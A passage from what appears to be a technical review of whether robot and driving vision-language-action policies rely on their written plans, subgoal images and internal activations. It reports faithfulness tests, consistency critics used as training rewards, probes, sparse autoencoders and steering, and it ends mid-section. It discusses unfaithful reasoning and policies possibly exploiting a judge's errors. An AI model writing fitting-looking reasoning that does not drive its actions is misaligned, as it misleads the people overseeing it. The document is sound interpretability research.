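where I⁺ is the image with the line on it. Neither the policy's own path nor its depth map appears in this formula. To make steering work, Lee and colleagues trained the policy on a separate set of 10.5 million examples in which the image already showed the correct path. They report top scores from human judges for steering. That is evidence that the robot can follow a line in its input, which is useful to a person who wants to direct it. It doesn't establish that an ordinary action, produced without any user's line, depended on the path that the policy displayed.

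The path would be easy to test separately because it consists of a few pairs of whole numbers between 0 and 255. After the policy generates a path to the cup, an experimenter could replace it with a path to the plate, leave the image and instruction unchanged, and let the policy continue to the action. If the arm still heads for the cup, the displayed path had little influence. For a finer measurement, the experimenter could shift the path slightly to one side and compare that shift with the shift in the arm's movement.

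### Imagined images

*CoT-VLA* (2025) generates a subgoal image, which shows how the scene should look a little later, and then a short sequence of actions to get there. *dVLA* (2025) generates both a subgoal image and written steps before the action.

A subgoal image contains far more detail than a sentence or a five-point path. If it shows the gripper around the cup's handle, a person can see which cup the robot is about to take and how. People can also compare the image afterwards with what the camera records. A good match shows that the forecast was accurate, but, as with MolmoAct's path, the image and the actions may still be separate predictions from the same input. In dVLA, the original image and the instruction precede the subgoal in the same sequence, so the model can predict the action directly from them without using the subgoal.

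The amount of detail in a subgoal image also has a drawback. The selectors that Jethani and colleagues studied could encode a digit in the position of a single pixel, and a full image can encode much more. A person looking at the cup and the gripper would not notice a faint change in the texture of the table. Even if the action depended strongly on the subgoal image, it might depend on a detail that no viewer would think to check.

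The object-swap experiment suggests a way to test this. Every task in LIBERO-Goal starts from the same scene, so an experimenter could give the policy the instruction for the stove but insert the subgoal image it generates for the wine bottle. The arm's direction would show whether the image or the instruction had more influence. To test whether the image's influence comes from its visible content, the experimenter could redraw it with the simulator, keeping the objects and the gripper in place. The redrawn image would look the same to a person but would lose any faint pattern the policy had added. If the arm responded only to the policy's original image, the image's apparent meaning would be a poor guide to what the robot was using.

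### Reasoning in hidden states

Writing text or drawing images takes time, and some newer policies do neither before they act. *DualCoT-VLA* (2026) gives its vision-language model two sets of extra tokens and uses the resulting hidden vectors as its reasoning. During training, one set has to match features from a separate depth-estimation network. The other goes to a separate, frozen language model, which has to produce a written chain of thought from it. The hidden vectors guide the network that generates the robot's actions by flow matching.

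The action network uses the vectors as an intermediate representation, which nobody can read, and doesn't receive the readable text. Rewriting a sentence therefore can't change the movement, just as overwriting a concept in HiMaCon can't. The correction that raised ECoT's success from 32% to 80% would have no effect here unless somebody found a way to turn the new sentence back into vectors.

That puts the text closer to a post-hoc explanation, although the designers built the translator in from the start. The action could depend on the vectors even if the text described them inaccurately. A fluent language model can write a sensible plan from a few clues. If the vectors indicate "cup" and little else, the model can add that the robot should approach the cup, close the gripper and lift, because people usually do that with a cup. Those extra steps might even match the movement, but they would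 come from the language model and not from the policy's reasoning.

To test such a translation, an experimenter has to change the vectors and observe both the text and the arm. For example, they could insert vectors from a run with a cup into a run with a plate. If the text changes from plate to cup and the arm also goes to the cup, the text and the action depend on something in common. If the arm still moves towards the plate despite the change in text, the translator is describing a part of the vectors that the action network doesn't use to choose the object.

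## Whether written reasoning agrees with the scene and the action

Changing a robot's written plan and watching what the arm does tests whether the movement depends on the plan. Checking whether the unchanged plan agrees with the scene and the robot's movement is easier, but the two tests can give opposite results. Suppose one part of a driving policy detects a red light and sends this information separately to a part that writes "stop for the red light" and a part that brakes. The sentence and the braking would always agree because both result from the same detection, but the car would still stop if someone changed the sentence to "drive on".

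### When the arm does something other than the plan

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) address cases where a policy writes a correct plan but makes the wrong movement. In one example, the policy writes that it needs to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. They define the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the actions that follow it. The gap is small if images recorded after the plan usually show that the robot has reached the written goal.

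This gap differs from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense because it compares only the written plan with the result. It widens when the arm reaches for the soup because of the plan but drops it, and it narrows even when the plan has no effect and the arm picks up the soup because most demonstrations showed that action.

Their policy is a version of π0, a VLA that generates actions by flow matching. They trained it on LIBERO demonstrations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had divided into subtasks, each with a one-sentence plan. The policy writes the whole plan, the completed parts and the next part, then acts until it outputs a signal to write again. After training on the smallest of three datasets, its plans for familiar tasks were always correct, so its failures on those tasks came from its movements.

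To reduce these failures, Wu and colleagues check the actions before the robot executes them. For each new plan, the policy generates ten action sequences, each run in its own copy of the simulator until the policy signals that it is ready to write again. GPT-4o then receives an image from the start of the episode, two images of the final state and the plan for this subtask, and judges whether the robot completed the subtask. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

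The table shows success rates after training on the largest dataset, with 50 trials per task.

| Test | No written plan (%) | Written plan (%) | Written plan and check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Rephrased instructions | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 72 | 81 | 91 |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84 | 91 | 98 |
| New background and camera position | 28 | 25 | 45 |
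| New combinations of learned skills | 16 | 38 | 53 |

The check helped in every row, though the gain on familiar tasks may be nearer six points than eight, because the printed average is 89% but the ten task results behind it average 91%. All the tests ran in simulation, where a copy of the simulator predicts the outcome almost perfectly. In effect, the robot gets up to ten attempts at each subtask and keeps the first one that GPT-4o accepts. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital replica to predict outcomes, and some of the predictions would be wrong. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, especially when one object hides another or when it has to judge whether the gripper is touching an object.

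### Does the check turn the plan into an explanation?

The robot's behaviour now depends on the text, because GPT-4o would accept different sequences if the plan named the butter instead of the soup. But this dependence comes from GPT-4o's selection, and the policy itself may still ignore the plan.

Suppose the policy never uses the text and reaches for the soup in 30% of its sequences and the cream cheese in the other 70%. With one sequence, the action fits the plan "pick up the soup" 30% of the time. With ten independent sequences and a perfect checker, at least one fits with probability

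1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Agreement rises from 30% to 97% without any change to the policy. The plan would correctly explain why the robot executed this sequence instead of the other nine, but not why the policy proposed it. It would also not explain how the arm grasped the can, because GPT-4o judges only the final state.

The results on new combinations of skills show that the method relies heavily on the proposals. The check added 15 percentage points after training on the largest dataset but made no improvement after training on the smallest (16% with it and 18% without), presumably because few of the ten proposed sequences were any good.

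A direct test of the policy would keep the state and instruction fixed and sample one batch of action sequences with the plan for the soup and another with the plan for the butter. Comparing the share of sequences in each batch that reach for the soup, before any selection, would show how much the plan influences what the policy proposes.

### Training data that builds in agreement

Like ECoT, some driving policies learn from explanations that other models wrote to fit recorded movements. In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), for example, a program first extracts the car's behaviour, such as slowing to a stop, from its recorded path. Vision-language models then propose reasons for that behaviour based on the scene, and the reason with the most agreement among them becomes the label.

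Foutter and colleagues label their data in a similar way. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the camera image with the car's path over the next six seconds drawn in red, a plan view of the same path and a chart of the car's speed. They instructed it to write a justification for the manoeuvre without mentioning the path or the charts. When the car slows down, the label always gives a reason that suits slowing down, but the driver may have slowed for a different reason.

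In Ganai, Luo and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, the recorded action also determines which traces stay in the training data. One model learns two jobs. In the first, it sees the scene and task C, writes a trace Z and then outputs an action A. In the second, it sees A as well and writes a trace to explain it. For each demonstration, the researchers sample several traces from the second job and keep one at random, with chances proportional to

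w(Z) = p(Z, A | C) / q(Z | C, A).

The numerator is the probability that the model would write this trace and take the demonstrated action without being given that action in advance. The denominator corrects for how likely the model is to write the trace when it is given the action. Ganai and colleagues report 28% higher success at manipulation than with policies trained to write every kind of reasoning. This is good evidence that the selected text is useful for training, but text can predict an action without determining it.

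Labels written in hindsight could also make a policy depend on its text. If the image doesn't show whether the driver turned left or right but the training text does, a network can reduce its error by using the text. The text helps less when another input, such as the car's recent motion, already reveals the turn.

To test whether the trajectories of driving VLAs depend on their written reasoning, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasoning for contradictory actions in the same scene, including emergency braking, a turn and hard acceleration. The trajectories stayed nearly identical as long as the policy had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. Removing the reasoning while keeping both inputs also hardly changed the trajectory. The paper concludes that these policies produce the reasoning in parallel with the trajectory, which is the common-cause case.

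The result doesn't hold equally for every policy. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared four driving VLAs and found that in two of them, AutoVLA and ORION, the presence or wording of the reasoning affected the trajectory more than its driving content did. When the researchers removed an object from the image, the models could update their text correctly, but the new trajectory did not always carry out the manoeuvre described in the text. So even text that correctly reflects a change in the scene may have little to do with how the car moves.

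### Better driving without better reasons

Before building their own critic, Foutter and colleagues examined Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs from NVIDIA. On 200 recorded scenes, they compared a version trained on annotated demonstrations with the version after reinforcement learning. An annotator saw the camera image and both versions' written responses, and judged whether the responses differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers also recorded which version's planned trajectory was closer to the human driver's, both along the road and sideways.

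If better reasoning caused the better trajectories, the newer version should have improved mostly in scenes where its text was better. Its sideways error did fall most reliably in those scenes, but it also fell where both responses were equally wrong about the scene and where the annotator preferred the older version's text. When the two responses were of similar quality, error along the road fell by similar amounts whether or not the reasoning fitted the scene. The older version did better only where the text had changed but neither response fitted the scene.

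Foutter and colleagues call the coupling weak and inconclusive, and the sample is too small to support a stronger claim. They sorted the 200 scenes into six groups averaging 33 scenes each. In a group of that size, one of two equally good versions could easily win anywhere from 33 to 67% of the scenes by chance. The comparison also measures quality rather than whether the trajectory depends on the reasoning. A wrong sentence can still control a trajectory, and a scene that is easy to describe may also be easier to drive through.

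### Five links and a critic

Foutter and colleagues measure agreement within a trace by checking five links. Four are between consecutive steps in the sequence of image, description, justification, command and trajectory. The fifth compares the justification directly with the trajectory, so that a policy can't pass if its justification is "slow down for the cyclist" but its command and trajectory both keep the speed constant.

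Their critic, Pinocchio, is a vision-language model with about four billion parameters that they fine-tuned to classify each link as consistent or inconsistent. Gemini labeled the 40,000 training traces, which came in equal numbers from four sources: Gemini's annotations, the driving policy's own output, traces with one part replaced by the same part from another scene, and traces into which Gemini had introduced a subtle contradiction.

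Four people judged 100 of the traces to check those labels. The table shows how often Gemini agreed with the human majority, excluding ties, and Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column shows Pinocchio's accuracy on 250 other traces, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases.

| Link | Gemini matches majority | κ between two people | κ between Gemini and a person | Pinocchio's accuracy |
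|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to description | 78 of 90 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.81 |
| Description to justification | 79 of 91 | 0.526 | 0.385 | 0.78 |
| Justification to command | 90 of 95 | 0.685 | 0.720 | 0.94 |
| Command to trajectory | 83 of 94 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.88 |
| Justification to trajectory | 83 of 94 | 0.587 | 0.628 | 0.90 |

Gemini agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other on four links, but less well on the link from description to justification. The ties left out are probably the hardest cases, so agreement with the majority looks a little better than it would on all 100 traces. Pinocchio's accuracy measures its agreement with Gemini, so its errors include Gemini's mistakes as well as its own.

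The labelling instructions also weaken two of the checks. For the link from description to justification, they tell Gemini to ignore the description and compare the justification with the camera image. The chain is supposed to exclude justifications that bypass the description, but this link can pass even if the description omits a pedestrian and the justification is "slow down for the pedestrian".

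A vague justification such as "Proceed with care" counts as consistent with almost any trajectory, so a policy could raise its consistency score by making fewer specific claims. The score should therefore be used alongside a measure of how specific the text is.

### Consistency as a reward

Foutter and colleagues then used Pinocchio in reinforcement learning on about 100,000 driving scenes. The policy generates 16 responses to each scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward combines the trajectory's closeness to the human driver's path, a term for correct formatting, and the sum of ln Pₑ over the five links, where Pₑ is the probability Pinocchio assigns to link e being consistent.

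Because of the logarithm, one link with a very low probability lowers the sum sharply. If all five links have a probability of 0.8, the sum is 5 × ln 0.8 ≈ −1.1. If four have a probability of 0.99 and the fifth has 0.05, the sum is about −3.0.

The comparison below uses about 20,000 scenes from Germany, while the training scenes came from the United States. Trajectory error is the average distance in metres between planned and driven positions. Gemini judged the consistency.

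| Reward in training | Trajectory error | All five links consistent (%) | Image to description (%) | Command to trajectory (%) | Justification to trajectory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.117 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Trajectory error only | 4.169 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Language-model judge | 4.282 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Text that predicts the trajectory | 5.546 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
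| Sensitivity to swapped text | 4.196 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

Training with Pinocchio gave the highest overall consistency, but trajectory error was about 4% higher than with the trajectory reward alone. Pinocchio's advantage came from the two links that involve the trajectory. Training with the language-model judge, which scored each trace against the one written for the human driver, made descriptions fit the image better than training with Pinocchio did.

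Pinocchio's lead of 3.9 points over the judge is hard to interpret, because Pinocchio learned from Gemini's labels and Gemini then graded the results. Some of the lead may come from learning what Gemini accepts. The lead was 2.4 points on about 15,000 held-out American scenes. The human check used traces from before this training, so it can't show whether the trained policy had learned to exploit Gemini's errors.

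The reward for trajectory error alone raised consistency by 15.7 points, even though it doesn't score the text. A common cause could produce much of this gain. Suppose the text names the human driver's choice, to brake or not, correctly 80% of the time, and the trajectory independently matches that choice 70% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

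If the trajectory improves to 90%, agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, even if the text and trajectory are unconnected. The actual results fit this account, since the two links in the table that involve the trajectory improved by 13.5 and 15.9 points, while the link from image to description improved by only 3.7. But they would also fit a policy that had learned to follow its text more closely.

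Another of the rewards comes much closer to testing whether the trajectory depends on the text. It replaces the policy's justification and command with text that implies a different manoeuvre, and rewards the policy if its own trajectory becomes less probable. Yet overall consistency was 43.9%, almost the same as with the trajectory reward alone. Either the training did not make the trajectory depend much more on the text, or it did so without making the two match in meaning. Foutter and colleagues don't report how strongly each trained policy responds to swapped text. That measurement would show whether the policy trained with Pinocchio relies more on its reasoning or has only become better at writing reasoning that fits.

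### Why consistency cannot prove mediation

Foutter and colleagues formally connect these checks to mediation, the condition that the scene affects the action only through the trace. They assume a perfect judge and a policy that meets this condition. Each part of the trace then comes only from the part before it, so the judge finds every neighbouring pair consistent. In a more distant pair, such as the justification and the trajectory, the information must have passed through the command between them, so the judge can trace it back and passes that pair too. A faithful policy therefore always gets a perfect score.

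A perfect consistency score is necessary for mediation but not sufficient, because a policy that can bypass its written reasoning when choosing actions can also write a consistent trace.

A low score also doesn't prove that the policy bypasses its written reasoning. Suppose a policy chooses its command from the justification alone and its trajectory from the command alone, but writes the wrong command one time in ten. It might write "The road ahead is clear, so continue", then give the command "turn right", and the car would turn right. A reader would call this trace inconsistent, even though it fully mediates the action.

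The checks are still useful to someone reading a trace. If the trace describes a red light as green, or describes braking while the planned speed rises, the reader has good reason not to rely on it, whatever the cause.

### Sixty-six inserted hazards

Rare events should show whether reasoning guides the car or merely accompanies ordinary driving. Foutter and colleagues therefore used Gemini to add a hazard to 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each policy's responses to the original and altered images. It separately scored the text, the trajectory, and their consistency with each other and the hazard as 0, 1 or 2, and only a 2 counted as success.

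| Policy | Text responds (%) | Trajectory responds (%) | Both fit the hazard and each other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Language-model judge | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Trajectory error only | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

Foutter and colleagues describe 7.6% against Alpamayo's 4.6% as a 1.6-fold improvement. If each scene gives one answer, these percentages correspond to five scenes and three. (Alpamayo's percentages fit 65 scenes better than 66.) Two equally good policies with eight successes between them would differ by at least this much about 70% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence of an improvement.

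The separate scores are more informative. On the same assumption, the policy trained with Pinocchio changed its trajectory appropriately in 21 scenes, but its text identified the hazard and stated a suitable response in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the car reacted without a clear explanation in the text. Information about the hazard may have affected the trajectory without appearing in the text, or vague wording may have been enough to change the trajectory. The unfamiliar painted image could also have altered the trajectory by itself.

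Individual cases show the opposite failure. After Gemini added a cyclist to one scene, the policy trained only on trajectory error generated the reasoning that it should slow down, but its planned trajectory sped up. Alpamayo generated the reasoning that it would yield, then steered without braking.

These results are harder to trust because Gemini wrote the original justifications, labelled Pinocchio's training data, made the hazards and judged the responses. If Gemini misses a certain kind of contradiction, the critic can learn to miss it too, and the evaluation will not reveal the problem. People scored a separate set of altered scenes to help refine the wording of the hazard instructions, but the agreement figures in the earlier table cover the five links, not these hazard scores.

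### More correct reasons without more reliance on them

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) measured both agreement and dependence for the same set of policies, which decide whether a chat assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. These policies don't control robots, but they also write reasoning before choosing an action. For example, the model, Qwen3-8B, might write that the group has accepted a wrong deadline and then choose to speak.

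Each conversation had a known reason for speaking from one of five categories, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. GPT-5 sorted the policy's stated reasons into the same categories. The stated reason matched the known one in 37.8% of cases before reinforcement learning, 42.5% after training that rewarded correct decisions, and 47.4% after training with an extra reward for decisions that changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short.

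Dependence on the reasoning did not increase in the same way. Mendi and Bent found that cutting the original policy's reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the usual format, which pushed the model towards speaking almost every time, so the 27.7% figure alone does not show strong dependence. Keeping half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did, and Mendi and Bent use this difference to measure how much the content matters.

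After training for correct decisions, the difference was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points in three runs. With the extra reward, it was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3. All six were below the original policy's 12.6, and the runs with the same reward varied more than the two rewards differed on average. The stated reasons had become more accurate, but there was no sign that the decisions relied on them more.

The rise in accuracy is uncertain. Judging by the mismatch counts, each policy had about 150 cases, so the increase from 37.8% to 47.4% is only about 1.7 standard errors. Two people who sorted 120 of the reasons agreed poorly with each other (κ = 0.21), although each agreed better with GPT-5 (κ = 0.42 and 0.53). Mendi and Bent therefore treat the absolute percentages as unreliable and warn that small differences between policies are within the labelling noise.

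They suggest that the extra reward failed because it compared complete reasoning with shortened reasoning and had no filler control, so a policy could earn it by becoming sensitive to any interruption. For a robot, the equivalent mistake would be to reward an arm for moving differently when its plan is missing, without checking that it also moves differently when the plan names another object.

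## Probing and altering hidden activations

Most robot policies don't display a plan, a list of concepts or selected objects, but they do compute thousands of numbers, called activations, between the camera image and the movement. Researchers can record these numbers, look for recognisable patterns in them and change them while the robot is running. The resulting explanations are partly intrinsic, because the activations are part of the policy's own computation, and partly post-hoc, because a researcher adds labels such as "speed" or "cup" after training. A label can therefore be wrong even when the pattern strongly affects the action, and a correct label doesn't guarantee that the pattern has any effect.

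In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), Li, Peng and colleagues labelled single units in policies that drove simulated cars and controlled walking robots. They recorded every unit's output and quantities such as speed and turning rate over five runs, then compared how the frequencies in these recordings changed over time. For each quantity, they chose the unit whose frequencies matched most closely and overrode its output to steer the robot. A two-legged robot trained only to move forward could then crouch, jump and do a backflip.

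Many joints of a walking robot swing at the same rate, so a unit can match the rhythm of a movement without causing it. Overriding the unit was therefore the essential test. These policies received a short list of measurements and no images. Wang and colleagues likewise used small networks when they fitted decision trees to single neurons. VLAs have far more units, and researchers have mostly looked for patterns spread across many of them.

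### Reading a value with a linear probe

A linear probe is a small model that predicts some fact ξ about the robot or the scene from the activations x in one layer of a trained policy:

ξ̂ = Wᵀx + b.

Researchers fit W and b to recorded examples for which they know ξ (the gripper's height, for instance), then test the predictions on other examples. This doesn't change the policy.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted probes to OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. They chose in advance to predict the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the commands that change them. In held-out data, probes on the best layer explained 81–100% of the variation in position and 53–99% of the variation in orientation, depending on the policy and dataset. The commands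 were harder to predict. Some of these policies receive readings of the robot's position as an input, so a successful probe may show only that the network retains those readings.

Finding information in an activation doesn't show that the policy uses it. The toy door policy could store the door's colour and multiply it by zero in the next layer. A probe would read the colour perfectly, but repainting the door would not change how the arm moves.

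In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five VLAs (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5). For comparison, they included ACT, Zhao and colleagues' policy for two-armed tasks, which takes no instruction. They ran more than 420,000 trials in all, mostly in simulation. In some, they replaced the correct instruction with an empty, negated or otherwise altered one. A linear probe on the late layers of each VLA identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy, but the policies differed widely in how much they needed the instruction.

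| Policy | LIBERO tasks | Success with correct instruction (%) | Success with empty instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| π0.5 | Object | 91.0 | 31.6 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| SmolVLA | Object | 89.2 | 0.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed an instruction on the Object tasks, while SmolVLA never succeeded without one. The probe's accuracy does not reflect these differences. Grant and colleagues conclude that the scene mostly determines the action and that language matters when the scene allows more than one goal. The Goal tasks, which all share one tabletop, fit this account. The drop from 91.0% to 31.6% for π0.5 on the Object tasks fits it less well, although part of the drop may occur because an empty instruction is unfamiliar to the model.

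A policy that depends on its instruction may still use only part of it. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

### Splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder

A probe can find only features that someone has thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It splits the activations into a large set of candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

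Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5. An encoder turns a vector of activations h into feature strengths z, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the vector as ĥ:

z = BatchTopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

BatchTopK keeps the largest values in a batch of examples and sets the others to zero, so that each example has 64 active features on average. In OpenVLA, about 64 out of 32,768 possible features thus have to describe 4,096 activations. Training minimises

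L = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖h⁽ⁱ⁾ − ĥ⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ L_aux.

The first term is the average squared error of the rebuilt vectors over a batch of B examples. The second, weighted by λ, revives features that have stopped being active.

Neither term in the SAE's training loss measures the robot's behaviour, so an SAE can rebuild the activations almost perfectly and still lose information the policy needs. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE captured 99.9% of the variance, but when Jin and colleagues replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones, success fell from 68.0% to zero. OpenVLA picks each number in its action from 256 bins, so a small error can select the wrong bin, and the robot often stalled. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded in at least 95.8% of runs with rebuilt activations at every layer they tested.

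The SAE also loses information about how a run will end. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a classifier predicted success or failure with 97.6% balanced accuracy from OpenVLA's original activations, but 79.4% from SAE features (chance is 50%). A list of SAE features can therefore describe the activations incompletely, even before anyone tries to name the features.

### Steering by adding a direction

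To steer a policy, a researcher adds a direction v to the activations of a layer while the policy runs,

x ← x + αv,

where α sets the strength. The later layers then compute the action from the altered values.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found directions without training a probe or an SAE. Part of each transformer layer outputs a sum

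Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ,

in which the weights fᵢ(x) depend on the input and the vectors wᵢ are fixed. Treating one of these vectors as if it were the network's final output gives a ranking of words, and the top words supply a label such as "slow" or "up". To steer, the researchers set the weights of a chosen group of vectors to a constant.

They first tried this on OpenVLA with ten long simulated tasks, running each task ten times per setting. On average, the gripper moved 27.7% further with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. The reported effect sizes range from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one setting apparently had almost no effect or a slightly reversed one.

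They then fine-tuned π0-FAST on a real arm with 75 demonstrations of moving a toy penguin into a basket. The operator lifted the penguin to a low, medium or high position, but the instruction never mentioned height. In ten runs per condition, raising the weights of six "low" vectors gave the lowest paths. Doing the same with six "high" vectors made little difference, perhaps because the policy's usual path was already high. Six random vectors also had little effect, which suggests that the choice of "low" vectors mattered, although the researchers tested only one random set.

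The test of speed on the real arm is weaker. At each step, the researchers computed the actions for every condition but executed only the unsteered one. The "slow" vectors produced smaller planned movements, but the test did not show whether the arm could complete the task at that speed. Three of the six "slow" vectors also have top words related to "safe", so the label reflects what the researchers were looking for more than what the vectors represent.

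Buurmeijer and colleagues instead steer with their probes, using the smallest change that brings the probe's prediction into a chosen range. If the prediction ξ̂ is above the limit ξ_max, they add

u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) W / ‖W‖².

With two activations, suppose that W = (3, 4), the predicted lift is 0.20 m and the limit is 0.10 m. Then u = −0.10 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.012, −0.016), which lowers the prediction by exactly 0.10 m. The formula guarantees only the probe's new prediction, so an experiment is needed to test whether the arm stays low.

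The researchers steered π0.5 in simulation and on a real arm. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted, based on 100 runs per method for the wine bottle and 50 for each of the others.

| Desired behaviour | No steering (%) | Changed instruction (%) | Häon's vectors (%) | Probe direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp wine bottle at base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp coffee mug by handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
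| Take banana, not fork | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Take glass bowl, not plastic | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The directions labelled by words gave mixed results here and had the opposite of the intended effect on the wine bottle. Jin and colleagues also tried them on a real robot that could approach red or yellow chips. Over ten runs per condition, the effects of the colour vectors overlapped with those of random vectors. So a vector can be close to the word "red" in the language model's vocabulary without guiding the arm to red objects.

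### Why steering is not yet an explanation

Add a third number u to the toy door policy, so that

a = 0.2z + 0.8h + u,

and let u be 0 in every ordinary run. Setting u to 5 moves the arm 5 cm, as reliably as anyone could wish. But u has never contributed to an ordinary movement, and an engineer who named it as the reason why the arm went to the door would be wrong. A direction that can change an action need not be the one that normally produces it.

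Steering can be useful without any such explanation. Buurmeijer and colleagues also tried to keep the arm below a certain height by limiting the movement that the policy commanded, and this worked well. The limit controls the arm from outside the policy and does not show how the policy chose its path.

Their probe directions are more likely than u to be part of the policy's normal process, because the probes were trained on the policy's own runs, in which it sometimes took the banana and sometimes the fork. The probe directions capture a difference in the activations that went with this choice, but that difference could still be a by-product of the choice, such as the network's record of where the arm was already heading.

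Removing a feature tests more directly whether ordinary runs depend on it. In the example, deleting u changes nothing. Comparison with random directions of the same size helps separate the effect of the labelled feature from that of disturbing the network, and measuring success over whole runs shows whether the robot can still do its job. Jin and colleagues and Grant and colleagues used all three checks. Buurmeijer and colleagues measured behaviour and success over whole runs, but removed no features and report no comparison with random directions. Häon and colleagues compared their vectors with random ones on the real arm, but removed none and report no success rates.

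### Removing features linked to events

Jin and colleagues wanted to choose SAE features by what the robot was doing rather than by how the features looked. Their program first finds the moments when the gripper's path bends, using the fewest points that reproduce the path to within a set error. It then groups similar moments from different runs of a task into events, such as grasping or releasing. A feature scores highly if its strength rises, falls or spikes around these events. Two other rankings favour features that are strong near the events or throughout the task.

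To remove a feature, they set its strength to zero and add only the resulting difference to the original activations:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z),

where Dec is the decoder and z′ is z after the edit. This keeps everything that the SAE failed to capture. They removed one feature at a time, five per ranking in OpenVLA and three in π0.5, for whole runs on LIBERO. π0.5 appears twice in the table, once for its vision-language backbone and once for its action head, called the action expert.

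| Network and layer | No removal (%) | Event features (%) | Strongest throughout the task (%) | Random features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

In OpenVLA, the event features mattered more than the strongest ones, which is good evidence that the ranking identifies something the policy relies on. It is weaker evidence that each feature stands for its event. Suppressing one task's top feature for an event lowered success about equally in that task and in a different one (17.8 and 17.3 percentage points). The features probably contribute to movements that many tasks share.

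Removing 16 random active features at once from the first layer of the π0.5 backbone cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.8% to 8.0%, so the small effects in this backbone don't mean that its features are unimportant. The features may be redundant, like the two numbers in the door policy that uses the larger one. Grant and colleagues likewise found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried.

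In the action expert, removal has the opposite problem, since removing almost any highly ranked feature makes the run fail. When the researchers removed one such feature in layer 5, the bowl rose 14.1 cm less and the robot failed in all 30 runs. This doesn't show that the feature represents lift height, because a robot that cannot complete its task may never lift the bowl properly, whatever the feature represents. Amplifying the feature by half raised the bowl only 0.9 cm more than usual, and doubling it raised the bowl 0.6 cm more. With an unrelated instruction, amplification didn't raise the bowl at all.

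Removing a strong feature changes the activations more than removing a weak one, so the comparison with random features also needs care. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues matched the sizes of the changes and used a gentler edit. In the π0.5 action expert, success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% for the SAE feature, to 79.5% for a direction from principal component analysis, an older way of finding the main directions of variation, and to 89.0% for a direction drawn from a random set. The difference between the SAE feature and the principal component direction is within the uncertainty. In OpenVLA, none of the matched changes had a detectable effect.

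SAE features also depend on the random seed used in training. When the researchers trained several SAEs on the same activations, at most two of the top five features matched between any pair. Removing the top features hurt the policy each time, so the policy is sensitive to them, but which features rank highest depends partly on the SAE.

### Replacing the activations with those from another task

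Grant and colleagues made a much larger change than removing one feature. They recorded a policy's activations during task A and inserted them into the same policy at every step of task B, while its cameras showed B's scene. They expected the robot to approach the relevant object in the new scene if the activations represented the idea of the task, and to repeat the path from A if the activations represented a movement to fixed coordinates.

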